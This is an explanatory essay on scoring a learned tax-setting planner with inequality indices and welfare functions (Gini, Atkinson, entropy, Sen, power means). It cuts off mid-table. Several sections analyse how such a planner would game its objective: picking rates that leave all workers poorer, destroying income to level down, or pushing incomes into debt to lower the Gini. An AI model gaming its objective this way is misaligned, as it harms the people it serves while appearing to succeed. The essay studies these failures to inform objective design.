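# Choosing a social objective for a learned policy: the Gini coefficient, welfare functions and how they are gamed

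## What it means to give a learned policy a social objective

A social objective is a rule that scores how well a whole group of people fares. Economists have used such rules for about a century to compare tax systems and countries. In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, and a learned policy comes from training instead of a programmer's instructions. Giving a learned policy a social objective means training it to raise the group's score.

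In a small version of the simulated economy from *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), with invented incomes, a system sets income tax for four workers. This system is called the planner, because its policy affects everyone in the economy. At the start of each tax year, it sets a rate for each income bracket, and the workers decide how much to work in response. The planner then collects the tax and pays the revenue back in equal shares. The four resulting after-tax incomes form the outcome vector. The social objective is a formula that turns this vector into one score, and the training procedure adjusts the planner so that rates that led to high scores become more likely.

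Suppose four workers earn 10, 20, 40 and 80, and the planner taxes half of any income above 20 and splits the revenue equally. The two higher earners pay 10 and 30, each worker gets 10 back, and the outcome vector is (20, 30, 40, 60). Now the planner raises the rate to 75 per cent. If everyone worked as before, the result would be (25, 35, 40, 50). But the top earner now keeps only a quarter of each additional unit, plus a small share of the revenue, and may cut back. If that worker earns 40 instead of 80, revenue drops to 30 and the outcome vector becomes (17.5, 27.5, 32.5, 32.5). Incomes are closer together, but all four workers have less than they had at the lower rate. The top earner has gained free time, but could have worked the same reduced hours at the old rate and ended with 35.

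### Policy, reward and beneficiary

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train such a planner. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training changes the system's internal settings so that well-rewarded actions become more frequent. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one step from now and as 0.81 if it arrives two steps from now. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards, and training searches for a policy with a high value.

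In standard reinforcement learning, the reward belongs to the system alone. Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a list of rewards, one for each beneficiary, where a beneficiary may be a person or a whole group, such as a religious community. They chose the word "beneficiary" to distinguish the people affected by the system's actions from the system itself. Each beneficiary has a separate value under a given policy, and these values make up the outcome vector.

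The planner still needs a single number to learn from. In the tax simulation of Zheng and colleagues, its reward at each step is the change in the social score from the previous step. The intermediate scores cancel when these changes are summed, so, discounting aside, the planner maximises the score at the end of the run.

The workers in that simulation also learn, each maximising a personal utility that rises with after-tax income and falls with labour. This makes training harder, because changing the tax rates changes which behaviour is best for the workers, and their changes in behaviour alter the effect of a given rate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this source of instability in two-level systems of this kind.

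### Inequality indices and welfare functions

Two families of formulas can turn an outcome vector into a number. An inequality index measures how unequal the entries are, usually regardless of their average. A welfare function scores how good the vector is overall. The example of the four workers shows how much these measures can differ. In the table, the average and the lowest income are simple welfare functions, and the poorer two workers' share of total income stands in for an inequality index (a higher share means less inequality).

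| Upper tax rate and response | Incomes after tax | Average | Lowest | Share of the poorer two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 20, 30, 40, 60 | 37.5 | 20 | 33% |
| 75 per cent, everyone works as before | 25, 35, 40, 50 | 37.5 | 25 | 40% |
| 75 per cent, top earner cuts back | 17.5, 27.5, 32.5, 32.5 | 27.5 | 17.5 | 41% |

The outcome in which the top earner cuts back is the best of the three by the share of the poorer two, but the worst by either welfare function. The welfare functions also differ from each other. If everyone works as before, the higher rate leaves the average unchanged and lifts the lowest income by 5, so training on the lowest income rewards a planner for raising the rate, while training on the average does not.

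Cousins and colleagues hold that algorithm designers should optimise whatever notion of fairness society, government and the affected groups agree on, rather than dictate one themselves. That is a reasonable division of labour, but someone must still choose a formula before training starts, and every formula fixes how much one person's gain weighs against another's loss.

### Five tests for a formula

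Economists compare formulas by checking them against general requirements. Five of these matter most here, and two people are enough to illustrate each.

Anonymity requires the same score for (10, 30) and (30, 10), so a planner could swap two people's outcomes without changing its score. This rules out favouritism, but it also means the score can't depend on who did the work or who has the greater need.

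Under the Pareto principle, a score should rise when someone gains and no one loses. The weak form, which is enough for most purposes, requires only that the score not fall. If incomes change from (10, 30) to (10, 40), the average rises from 20 to 25 and satisfies the principle. The lowest income stays at 10, so it satisfies only the weak form. An inequality index worsens because the gap has widened, so it fails both forms. A change from (10, 40) to (10, 10) brings the index to perfect equality although nobody is better off, which philosophers call levelling down.

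Under the transfer principle, which goes back to the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one should not lower a welfare score or raise an inequality index, provided the richer person ends up no poorer than the other. Moving 5 in this way changes (10, 30) to (15, 25). Without the condition, the principle would also cover a transfer of 20, which gives (30, 10) and only changes which of the two is poor. The average satisfies the principle weakly, since it is 20 before and after. The principle covers only transfers in which nothing is lost. If taking 5 from the richer person delivers only 3 to the poorer one, the result is (13, 25), and a formula that satisfies the principle may rank this above or below (10, 30).

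Scale invariance means that the unit of account should not matter. An inequality index should have the same value for (10, 30) in pounds as for (1000, 3000) in pence. A welfare function should keep the same ranking when incomes are rescaled, so if it ranks (15, 25) above (10, 30), it should also rank (1500, 2500) above (1000, 3000). Its value should still change with scale, because otherwise doubling everyone's income would not count as an improvement.

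Population replication duplicates every member of a society, so (10, 30) becomes (10, 10, 30, 30). Average income stays the same, and an inequality index should too, but total income doubles from 40 to 80. If a planner maximises total income and its decisions affect who belongs to the population, it can therefore raise its score by including more people, even if no one's income improves.

### The Lorenz curve

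Most inequality indices are based on a diagram that the American economist Max Lorenz proposed in 1905. It plots the share of total income held by the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20%, and so on up to the whole population. If everyone has the same income, the curve is a straight diagonal line, and the more unequal the incomes, the further it falls below that line.

At the 50 per cent rate, the poorest of the four workers has 13 per cent of all income, the poorest two have 33 per cent and the poorest three have 60 per cent. At the 75 per cent rate, after the top earner cuts back, these shares are 16, 41 and 70 per cent. The curve has moved closer to the diagonal at every point, so no index that satisfies anonymity, the transfer principle, scale invariance and population replication can rank the new distribution as more unequal. A designer who disliked this result could not change it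 by choosing another such index. The curve plots only shares, so it does not show that total income fell by more than a quarter.

Curves can also cross. If everyone had kept working at the 75 per cent rate, the figures would have been 17, 40 and 67 per cent. The poorest worker's share would have been slightly larger than in the outcome where the top earner cuts back, and the poorer half's share slightly smaller. When curves cross, the four tests do not settle the order, and two respectable indices may rank the outcomes differently.

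### Goodhart's law and two kinds of gaming

Any such score is a stand-in for something its designers care about. The best-known warning about stand-ins comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks looked for a measure of the money supply that had moved steadily with national income, and adopted it as a target. By 1975 many of these links between money and income had broken down, and the worst breakdowns tended to affect the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a first-person account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases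 to be a good measure".

*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains the mechanism with wedding rings. Sales of rings in April predict weddings in June and, less closely, births a year or so later. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would achieve little, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying. The correlation held under the conditions in which people had been buying rings, and the policy changed those conditions.

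Either side of a policy can cause the collapse. In gaming by the governed, people or simulated agents change their behaviour or their reports to profit from how the measure works. At the 50 per cent rate, a worker who earns 40 in one year and nothing in the next pays 10 in tax, while a worker who earns 20 in each year pays nothing. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also titled *The AI Economist*, found that simulated workers learned to shift income between tax periods in this way. Working less because the rate went up is an ordinary response to a tax and hardly counts as gaming, though the line between the two is not sharp.

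Gaming by the optimiser occurs when the planner itself raises its score in ways that do not serve the score's purpose. Without any deception by the workers, a planner whose reward is the income share of the poorer two would learn to choose the 75 per cent rate, which leaves all four worse off.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, make a similar distinction. Three of their four mechanisms can arise from the regulator's own selection or intervention, while the fourth, which they call adversarial, requires another agent with different goals. Their example is a teacher who alters test scores. This is gaming by the governed if a school authority uses the scores to steer, but the regulator manipulating its own metric if the teacher does. Goodhart observed in *Goodhart's law* that the two can reinforce each other, since authorities that have announced a target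 may overlook manipulation by those they regulate so that they can claim success.

Letting simulated workers adapt during training deals with part of the problem, because the planner is trained against their tricks before anyone applies its policy. But this training covers only the tricks that the simulation allows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the advantage of learned tax schedules depends on the chosen welfare function and on people not responding in ways outside the modelled actions.

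### From describing a country to steering it

A statistical office computes an inequality index from incomes that already exist. Few of the many decisions that produced those incomes were made with the index in mind, and a reader who wants to know the average income can find it in the next column. The index's omissions therefore do little harm in that setting.

An optimiser instead tries one tax schedule after another and keeps whatever raises the chosen measure. Zheng and colleagues say their method compares billions of economic designs. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that training a deep learning model means improving a cost function, so the measure is the target by definition. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI systems, says that optimisation amplifies slight differences between the stated aim and the real one.

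In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any score's lead over the mean is noise. If thousands of tax schedules are each simulated for one year, the one with the highest score probably got there partly by luck.

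A more serious failure occurs when the search moves outside the range in which the measure was informative. Even if low inequality went together with good lives for the poor in every existing country, we could infer little from that about a planner that can tax all income at 100 per cent. If the revenue were paid back in equal shares, all four workers would end up with the same income whatever they earned. Any inequality index would record perfect equality, but a worker who earned another 10 would keep only 2.5 of it.

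A measure does not always fail when it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal decides which form applies, and that harm is more likely when very large discrepancies are rare but not vanishingly rare. Their proof assumes that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and find that the nature of the effect stays the same as long as extreme values of both goal and discrepancy are very rare. They also construct a case with a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which over-optimisation occurs. A designer will seldom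 know these distributions in advance, but can see the discrepancy in an inequality index without them, because average income can fall almost to zero while the index stays at its best possible value.

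## Inequality indices and why none can stand alone as an objective

The Gini coefficient is the best-known inequality index. The main alternatives are the Atkinson index and the generalized entropy family. The Hoover index is simpler. All of them are zero when everyone has the same income, but they give different weights to the gaps between people, so planners trained on different indices would learn to help different people. In the formulas below, n is the number of people, μ is their mean income and xᵢ is the income of person i. The running example is three people with incomes of 10, 20 and 30.

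### The Gini coefficient

Corrado Gini, an Italian statistician, published his measure in 1912. It adds up the income gaps between all pairs of people, then divides by a term that removes the effect of population size and average income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

In the example, the gaps are 10, 10 and 20. The double sum counts each gap twice, which makes 80, so the Gini is 80 / (2 × 9 × 20), or about 0.22. Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, finds it a compelling argument for the Gini that it has a plain meaning, as the expected gap between two people picked at random, scaled by the mean. On Lorenz's diagram, the Gini is the area between the curve and the diagonal as a share of the triangle under the diagonal.

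The lowest possible value of the Gini coefficient is 0. The highest is (n − 1)/n, when one person has everything, as Subramanian (2025) notes in *Some Considerations Relating to the Measurement and Mitigation of Inequality*. For four workers that is 0.75. Some authors divide by n(n − 1) instead of n², which makes the maximum exactly 1 and raises the value for (10, 20, 30) to 0.33. The two versions are nearly equal for a country of millions, but in a simulation with four workers the second is a third larger.

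An equivalent formula weights the income at rank i, counting from the lowest, by 2i − n − 1. For three people the weights are −2, 0 and 2. A transfer of t from the person at rank j to a poorer person at rank i therefore lowers the Gini by 2(j − i)t/(n²μ), as long as nobody changes rank. The effect depends on how many ranks separate the two people, not on the gap between their incomes.

### The Atkinson index

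Gini wanted only to describe incomes. In 1920 Dalton argued that economists should care about how unequal incomes affect economic welfare, and Gini replied that the Italian methods had a different purpose. *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy* (Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues, 2017) recounts this exchange. It also describes the British economist Anthony Atkinson's 1970 position that some concept of social welfare lies behind every inequality measure and that economists should make it explicit.

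Atkinson's index starts from the equally distributed equivalent, the income that would be exactly as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. The index is the percentage by which this income falls short of the mean:

A = 1 − [(1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ/μ)^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

The positive parameter ε sets the degree of inequality aversion, and a higher ε makes the index more sensitive to the lowest incomes. The index lies between 0 and 1. At ε = 1 it is defined by the formula's limit, 1 − G/μ, where G is the geometric mean. For incomes of 10, 20 and 30, G is 18.2 and the index is 0.09, so by this standard the three people would be just as well off if they had 9 per cent less total income, shared equally. At ε = 2 the index is 0.18. As ε grows, the index approaches 1 − 10/20 = 0.5, which depends only on the mean and the poorest person's income.

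*Comparing Income Distributions* reads inequality aversion as a judge's tolerance for losses when money moves from a richer person to a poorer one.

If one person has twice the income of another, a small amount of money is worth 2^ε times as much to the poorer of the two. At ε = 1, the judge would accept losing up to half of a small transfer from the richer person to the poorer, and at ε = 2, up to three quarters. The 2021 paper also argues that even professional economists still report measures that use completely inappropriate values.

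### Generalized entropy and the Hoover index

The generalized entropy family extends two indices that the economist Henri Theil took from information theory in 1967:

GE(α) = [(1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ/μ)^α − 1] / (α² − α)

Theil's two indices are the limits of GE(α) at α = 0 and α = 1. GE(0) is the average of −ln(xᵢ/μ), and GE(1) is the average of (xᵢ/μ) ln(xᵢ/μ). For (10, 20, 30), GE(0) is 0.096, GE(1) is 0.087 and GE(2) is 0.083. The minimum is always 0. The maximum of GE(1) is ln n, while GE(0) has no upper limit. Cowell notes that a high positive α makes the index very sensitive to transfers among the rich, and a negative α makes it sensitive to transfers among the poor. For α < 1, GE(α) ranks distributions exactly as the Atkinson index with ε = 1 − α does.

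Generalized entropy indices, unlike the Gini, can be split into inequality within groups and inequality between them. Suppose one region has incomes of 10, 14 and 30 and another has 20 and 22. If the first region's incomes change to 8, 17 and 29, its mean stays the same and its own Gini rises from 0.247 to 0.259, but the Gini for all five people falls from 0.200 to 0.196. The change narrows the gap between the first region's second and third earners, and the national Gini gives that gap more weight because the other region's two people rank between them. A planner trained to lower the national Gini would therefore be rewarded for making the first region more unequal. Under a generalized entropy index, a rise in one region's inequality always raises the national figure if the regions' means and populations and the other region's inequality stay the same.

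The Hoover index is the share of total income that would have to change hands to make all incomes equal. In the example that is 10 out of 60, or 0.17. Its maximum is (n − 1)/n, like the Gini's. A transfer between two people who both stay below the mean leaves the index unchanged, so a planner trained on it gets no reward for moving money from someone just below the mean to someone with almost nothing.

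Subramanian gives a pair of distributions on which the other indices disagree. The first is (10, 20, 25, 45, 50). Moving 5 from the second person to the poorest and another 5 from the fourth person to the richest gives the second, (15, 15, 25, 40, 55). The Gini stays at 0.28 because each transfer spans one rank, so their effects cancel. The Atkinson index at ε = 1 falls from 0.143 to 0.126 because the poorest person gained, while GE(2) rises from 0.128 to 0.133 because the richest did. Subramanian proposes combining the Gini with a measure of how far the mean falls short of the top income, and this composite rises from 0.592 to 0.633.

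### Zero and negative incomes

The Gini, the Hoover index and GE(1) can all handle incomes of zero. But if even one person has no income, the Atkinson index at ε = 1 or above equals 1 and GE(0) is infinite. Programmers can avoid this by replacing zeros with a small positive floor, but the result then depends heavily on the floor they choose. If 10 per cent of people are at the floor and the rest have equal incomes, the Atkinson index at ε = 1 is 0.30 when the floor is 1 per cent of the others' income, and 0.56 when it is 0.01 per cent.

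Negative entries arise when people have debts, or when the outcome vector holds utilities from which the cost of labour has been subtracted. Logarithms and most fractional powers of these entries are undefined. The Gini is still defined, but it can exceed 1; for (−20, 10, 40) it is 1.33. If the mean is negative, so is the Gini, and it falls without limit as the mean approaches zero from below. A planner told to minimise the Gini could therefore achieve a very low value by pushing the group as a whole slightly into debt.

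### Three societies with a Gini of 0.1

Very different distributions can share one Gini value. In the table below, the society with one rich person has a million members.

| Society | Gini | Hoover | Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | Atkinson, ε = 1 | GE(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% have nothing, the rest are equal | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.11 |
| One person has 10% of all income, the rest are equal | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.06 |
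| Half the people earn 1.5 times as much as the other half | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Critics of the Gini argue that mass destitution is clearly worse than a moderate gap between two halves of a population, and that an index which gives both the same score is a poor guide to policy. The Gini also responds weakly to the depth of poverty. It would again be 0.1 if about 11 per cent of people earned a tenth of what everyone else did, though they might survive on that income and could not survive on nothing. The Atkinson index assumes that an extra 1,000 pounds matters more to someone on 10,000 than to someone on 100,000, and it measures inequality as lost income. At ε = 1, the society of two halves could give up 2 per cent of its income in exchange for equal shares and be no worse off by this measure.

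Read the same way, an index of 1 for the society with destitution means that everyone having nothing would be just as good as nine people in ten living comfortably, which few people would accept. At ε = 0.5 the index no longer implies this, but it also no longer distinguishes destitution from one very rich person. GE(1) rates the society with one very rich person as far more unequal than the other two, which may suit someone who worries about concentrated economic power. The example is a good reason not to rely on the Gini alone. The case for Atkinson's index depends on ε and on which kind of inequality the designer most wants to prevent.

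### What defenders of the Gini say

The effect of a small transfer on the Gini grows with the number of ranks it crosses. A transfer from the richest person to the poorest therefore has the largest effect, twice that of an equal transfer from the richest to the median person. Gastwirth, in *Is the Gini index of inequality overly sensitive to changes*, disputes the common complaint that the Gini reacts too much to changes in the middle of the distribution, and traces it to Atkinson's 1970 article.

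Aaberge and colleagues, however, say it is universally acknowledged that the Gini is especially sensitive to the centre of the distribution. Both claims can be true. Many people earn close to the typical income, so someone on 31,000 pounds may stand a million places above someone on 30,000, while 1,000 pounds near the top may span only a few hundred places. Transfers across a given income gap therefore reduce the Gini most in the middle, but a planner who can choose any donor and recipient would reduce it most by transferring from top to bottom.

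The Gini also has a basis in welfare. Aaberge and colleagues credit John Weymark and Menahem Yaari with showing in the 1980s that it is as well justified as Atkinson's measures. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* writes both indices as (μ − a)/μ, where μ is mean income and a is a kind of average that gives extra weight to low incomes. The extra weight depends on how low an income is in Atkinson's index and on its rank in the Gini.

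### When Lorenz curves cross

Atkinson's 1970 article also showed when economists can rank two distributions without choosing an index. Suppose the distributions have the same mean and one Lorenz curve lies above the other throughout. Then a series of transfers from richer to poorer people can turn the distribution with the lower curve into the one with the higher curve, and every welfare function that strictly satisfies the transfer principle assigns a higher value to the latter. In Cowell's example, the Lorenz curve for US household incomes in 2004 lay below that for 1974. Every index he reports rose, but by different amounts. The Gini rose 18 per cent, from 0.395 to 0.466, while GE(0) rose 54 per cent, from 0.352 to 0.542.

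The size of a change in the Gini has no firm meaning. Cowell asks why one should not use the square or the logarithm of the Gini, since either would rank distributions identically. The choice matters, however, to a planner that maximises an expected score. Suppose it chooses between a tax schedule that always leads to a Gini of 0.30 and one that leads to 0.10 or 0.48 with equal probability. The risky schedule has the lower average Gini, 0.29, but the higher average squared Gini, so squaring the index reverses the planner's choice.

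If two Lorenz curves cross, inequality indices can rank the distributions in opposite orders. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* compares six incomes of 4, 5, 6, 7, 14 and 16 thousand dollars with a second set that has the same total, but in which the poorest person has 3.4, the second person 6.1 and the fourth 6.5. The Gini falls slightly, from 0.282 to 0.280, while the Atkinson index based on the geometric mean rises from 0.127 to 0.132 because the poorest person has lost income.

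The curves for the four taxed workers at the 75 per cent rate also cross. The Gini is 0.133 if everyone works as before and 0.114 if the top earner cuts back, so minimising it would select the outcome in which everyone has less. Minimising the Atkinson index at ε = 1 would select the same outcome by a narrow margin. At ε = 2 the order reverses, with an index of 0.061 if everyone works as before and 0.062 if the top earner cuts back. LIS (2017), a data centre for research on incomes, concludes from Atkinson's work that when the curves cannot rank two distributions, an analyst may have to choose a specific welfare function, and that any such function can be converted into an index and back.

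### Relative and absolute inequality

Doubling the incomes (10, 20, 30) gives (20, 40, 60). The Gini is still 0.22, but the richest person is now 40 ahead of the poorest instead of 20. Whether inequality has grown depends on whether one looks at ratios or differences. An absolute index stays the same when everyone gains an equal amount. One example is the absolute Gini, which is the Gini multiplied by the mean. It is 4.4 for (10, 20, 30), still 4.4 when everyone gains 10 to give (20, 30, 40), and 8.9 after the doubling.

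In 1976, the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm called relative measures "rightist" and absolute ones "leftist", with "centrist" measures in between, according to Developing Economics' *Unequal Inequalities Revisited* (2017). A centrist index rises when all incomes double and falls when everyone receives the same amount. The article repeats one of Subramanian's arguments against purely absolute measures: few people would say that a society where one person has nothing and another has a million dollars is just as unequal as one where they have one million and two million.

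Most researchers use relative measures, according to *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare*. Cowell allows that these measures are less attractive for judging redistribution at different stages of economic growth, since a change in income shares that reduces inequality in a poor society might not seem to do so in a prosperous one. Both relative and absolute indices have faults as targets. A planner trained on a relative index has no reason to prefer incomes of (20, 40, 60) to (10, 20, 30), although everyone has twice as much. A planner trained on an absolute index has a reason to avoid (20, 40, 60), because the gaps between incomes are larger, and could improve its score by halving every income.

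### What the planner learns from

During training, a planner responds to how the score changes when outcomes change slightly. With incomes of (20, 30, 40, 60), giving the poorest worker one more unit of income lowers the Gini by 0.0064, and giving it to the second worker lowers the Gini by 0.0031. Giving it to the third worker raises the Gini by 0.0002, and giving it to the richest raises it by 0.0035.

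The Gini's response to a transfer depends on the workers' ranks. For a given total income, moving one unit from the second worker to the poorest lowers the Gini by 1/300 whether the poorest has 20 or 5. Under the Atkinson index at ε = 1, the value of an extra unit is inversely proportional to income, so a unit is worth four times as much to a worker on 5 as to one on 20. This gives the planner a stronger reason to help the very poor, but it also lets one extremely low income dominate the index. If 99 workers have 100 each and the last worker's income drops from 1 to 0.01, the Atkinson index rises from 0.035 to 0.079, while the Gini hardly changes.

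The absolute differences in the Gini's formula also create kinks where two incomes are equal. Suppose two people have incomes of 18 and 22. Moving one unit from the richer to the poorer gives (19, 21) and lowers the Gini from 0.05 to 0.025. Moving a second gives (20, 20) and lowers it to 0, but moving a third in the same direction gives (21, 19) and raises it back to 0.025. The slope changes sign at the tie but stays equally steep, so a training method that follows the slope in steps of fixed size can keep jumping back and forth across the tie. The Atkinson index at ε = 1 falls by 0.0038 for the first unit and 0.0013 for the second, so its slope flattens as the incomes converge. That makes training smoother but leaves little incentive to close the last small gaps.

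Kinks matter most when the training method differentiates the formula. Zheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which needs only the value of the score, and random variation in outcomes smooths the kinks further. The rank weights still matter, however, because they determine how much reward each change brings.

### Burning income

Despite their differences, all of these indices can improve when income is destroyed and nobody gains. Destroying 10 of the richest person's income turns (10, 20, 30) into (10, 20, 20) and lowers the Gini from 0.22 to 0.13. Destroying another 10 from each of the two richer people lowers it to 0, although half of the group's original income is gone and the poorest person still has 10. The Atkinson, generalized entropy and Hoover indices also fall to 0, as does Subramanian's composite. Philosophers disagree about whether such levelling down is an improvement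 in any respect, but it earns the best possible score on an inequality index.

Sharing the original 60 equally would give (20, 20, 20), which also scores 0. Because (10, 10, 10) has the same score, a planner will settle on whichever its training reaches first. Equal sharing may well be harder to reach, because people may work less if they expect to lose what they earn, whereas wasting the income of the better-off needs no one's cooperation.

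Gastwirth shows that, in a large population, extra income raises the Gini coefficient, G, if the recipient stands above the percentile 50 + 50G. Destroying a little of that person's income therefore lowers it. This applies to the top 25 per cent of people at a Gini of 0.5, the top 35 per cent at 0.3 and the top 45 per cent at 0.1. As the planner comes closer to equality, there are therefore more people whose losses improve its score.

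A designer could set a floor on average income. That rules out the worst cases, but above the floor the planner can still trade any amount of income for a slightly lower index. The alternative is to put average income into the objective, as the economist Amartya Sen did by multiplying it by (1 − G). This gives 15.6 for (10, 20, 30) and only 10 for (10, 10, 10).

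## Welfare functions that combine the total and its distribution

Multiplying average income by 1 minus an inequality index gives a welfare function. The score is an amount of income, equal to the average if everyone has the same income and lower otherwise. The Sen and Atkinson welfare functions both have this form. Both satisfy the Pareto principle when incomes are positive, so destroying someone's income always lowers the score.

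The two functions can still differ in how much total income they treat as worth giving up for a more equal distribution. Suppose a planner can choose between four outcomes for three people: P = (1, 10, 40), Q = (2, 20, 20), R = (8, 10, 12) and S = (9, 9, 9). Each entry can be a person's income or their utility, a number for how well off they are. Switching between any two outcomes makes someone better off and someone else worse off, so the Pareto principle does not rank any outcome above another.

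### Sen's function and its hidden weights

Sen (1976), in *Real National Income*, used the Gini as the index. Option Q has a mean of 14 and a Gini of 0.286, so its score is 10. The rank formula for the Gini, with its weights of 2i − n − 1 and a denominator of n²μ, shows what the multiplication does. Multiplying by μ removes the mean from the denominator, and subtracting the result from μ leaves a weighted sum:

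μ(1 − G) = Σᵢ [2(n − i) + 1] xᵢ / n²

For three people, the weights are 5/9 for the poorest, 3/9 for the middle person and 1/9 for the richest. For Q, the weighted sum is (5 × 2 + 3 × 20 + 1 × 20) / 9, which is again 10.

Drawing incomes at random produces the same weights. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes Sen's function as the expected value of the lower of two randomly drawn incomes. If the same person can be drawn twice, three people give nine equally likely pairs. The poorest person's income is the lower one in five pairs, the middle person's in three, and the richest person's in one, when that person is drawn twice.

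All the weights are positive, so an extra unit of income raises the score whoever receives it. Stark and Budzinski (2021), in *A Social-Psychological Reconstruction of Amartya Sen’s Measures of Inequality and Social Welfare*, prove this and call it surprising, since a function that penalises inequality might be expected to reject some gains by the rich. Such a gain raises the Gini, but the rise in the mean always outweighs it. However, the richest person's weight can be very small. Among a million people, an extra pound for the poorest raises the score almost two million times as much as one for the richest.

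Stark and Budzinski also give a reason for using the Gini in particular, which they say Sen did not supply. They define a person's relative deprivation as the sum of the gaps between that person's income and each higher income, divided by the population. Sen's function then equals total income minus total deprivation, divided by the number of people. In Q only the poorest person is deprived, by (18 + 18) / 3 = 12, so the function's value is (42 − 12) / 3 = 10. This reason supports the function only to the extent that having less than others is itself a harm, and that the harm grows in proportion to the gap.

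In small groups, the choice between the two versions of the Gini can change which option scores highest. The version that divides by n(n − 1) corresponds to drawing two different people, so the weights become 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The richest person's income no longer counts, so the function satisfies the Pareto principle only weakly. Q has the highest score of the four options under the standard version, but under this one Q scores 8 and S wins with 9.

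### The generalized Gini function

Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, opened up the choice of weights. A generalized Gini function sorts outcomes from worst to best, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

W = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ and w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0

The weights usually sum to 1. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the worst outcome gives maximin. Sen's function lies between these extremes. Creedy and Subramanian start from a similar function whose weights are inverse ranks (3, 2 and 1 for three people, before scaling) and generalise it with Fibonacci-type sequences.

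A simple way to set the weights is to choose the number of draws in the lottery. One draw gives the average, two draws give Sen's function, and the expected lowest of three draws gives weights of 19/27, 7/27 and 1/27. With these last weights, S scores highest at 9, followed by R at 8.7 and Q at 7.3. R wins only if the weights fall in a narrow range. For example, weights of 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13 give it 9.02, just ahead of S.

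Because the weights depend on rank, whether a transfer between two people raises the score can depend on the income of a third person whom the transfer does not affect. Suppose a policy would take 4 from someone who has 20 and give 2 to someone who has 10, with the rest lost. If the third person has 30, the policy lowers the score on Sen's function from 140/9 to 138/9. If the third person has 0, it raises the score from 50/9 to 52/9.

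### Power means, from the average to the lowest outcome

Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent belongs to a family that has no such dependence on bystanders, the power means:

W = [(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢᵖ]^(1/p)

The power p equals 1 − ε, where ε is Atkinson's inequality aversion. At p = 1, the formula gives the average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, or Nash welfare, which ranks outcome vectors in the same order as the product of their entries. As p approaches −∞, it approaches the lowest outcome. Computer scientists often write the family as alpha-fairness, the sum of xᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), or of log xᵢ at α = 1. With α = 1 − p, alpha-fairness ranks outcome vectors in the same order as the power mean.

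A small gain to someone with outcome x has a weight proportional to x^(p−1). Under Nash welfare, where p = 0, the weight is proportional to 1/x, as *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes for a system with several objectives. A 10 per cent gain to any one person raises the product of everyone's outcomes by 10 per cent.

The power must be at most 1 for the function to satisfy the transfer principle, as *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) notes. Above 1, the function favours transfers from poor to rich. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses power means to design voting rules. It includes the opposite extreme from maximin, where the score equals the highest utility, but mainly as an example of unfairness.

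The power mean is highest for P when p is above about 0.44, for Q between 0.11 and 0.44, for R between −7.6 and 0.11, and for S below −7.6. A designer who prefers S to R must therefore be very averse to inequality. At the value of p where the two tie, a small gain counts about 32 times as much for someone who has 8 as for someone who has 12.

### Maximin and leximin

Maximin also selects S, whose lowest outcome is 9. It depends only on the worst-off person's outcome, so it would score (9, 9, 9) and (9, 12, 15) equally. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second worst-off people, then the third, and so on, so it would choose (9, 12, 15).

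| Option | Outcomes | Sum | Sen's function | Nash welfare (product) | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 10, 40 | **51** | 8.3 | 400 | 1 |
| Q | 2, 20, 20 | 42 | **10.0** | 800 | 2 |
| R | 8, 10, 12 | 30 | 9.1 | **960** | 8 |
| S | 9, 9, 9 | 27 | 9.0 | 729 | **9** |

Leximin is a ranking, and if outcomes can take any value on a continuous scale, no numerical score can reproduce it exactly. This is awkward for a system that learns from a numerical reward. A generalized Gini function with steeply falling weights can approximate it. For whole-number outcomes from 0 to 100, the function matches leximin exactly if each weight is 101 times the next.

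Under maximin and leximin, no gain to others, however large, can make up for a loss to the worst-off person. If the lowest outcome fell from 9 to 8.99 while everyone else's rose to 1,000, both would rank the result as worse.

### Tests and axioms

All these functions satisfy anonymity, and multiplying every outcome by the same positive number doesn't change any of their rankings. They differ on the other three tests.

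| Function | Someone gains and no one loses | Transfer from richer to poorer | Every person duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
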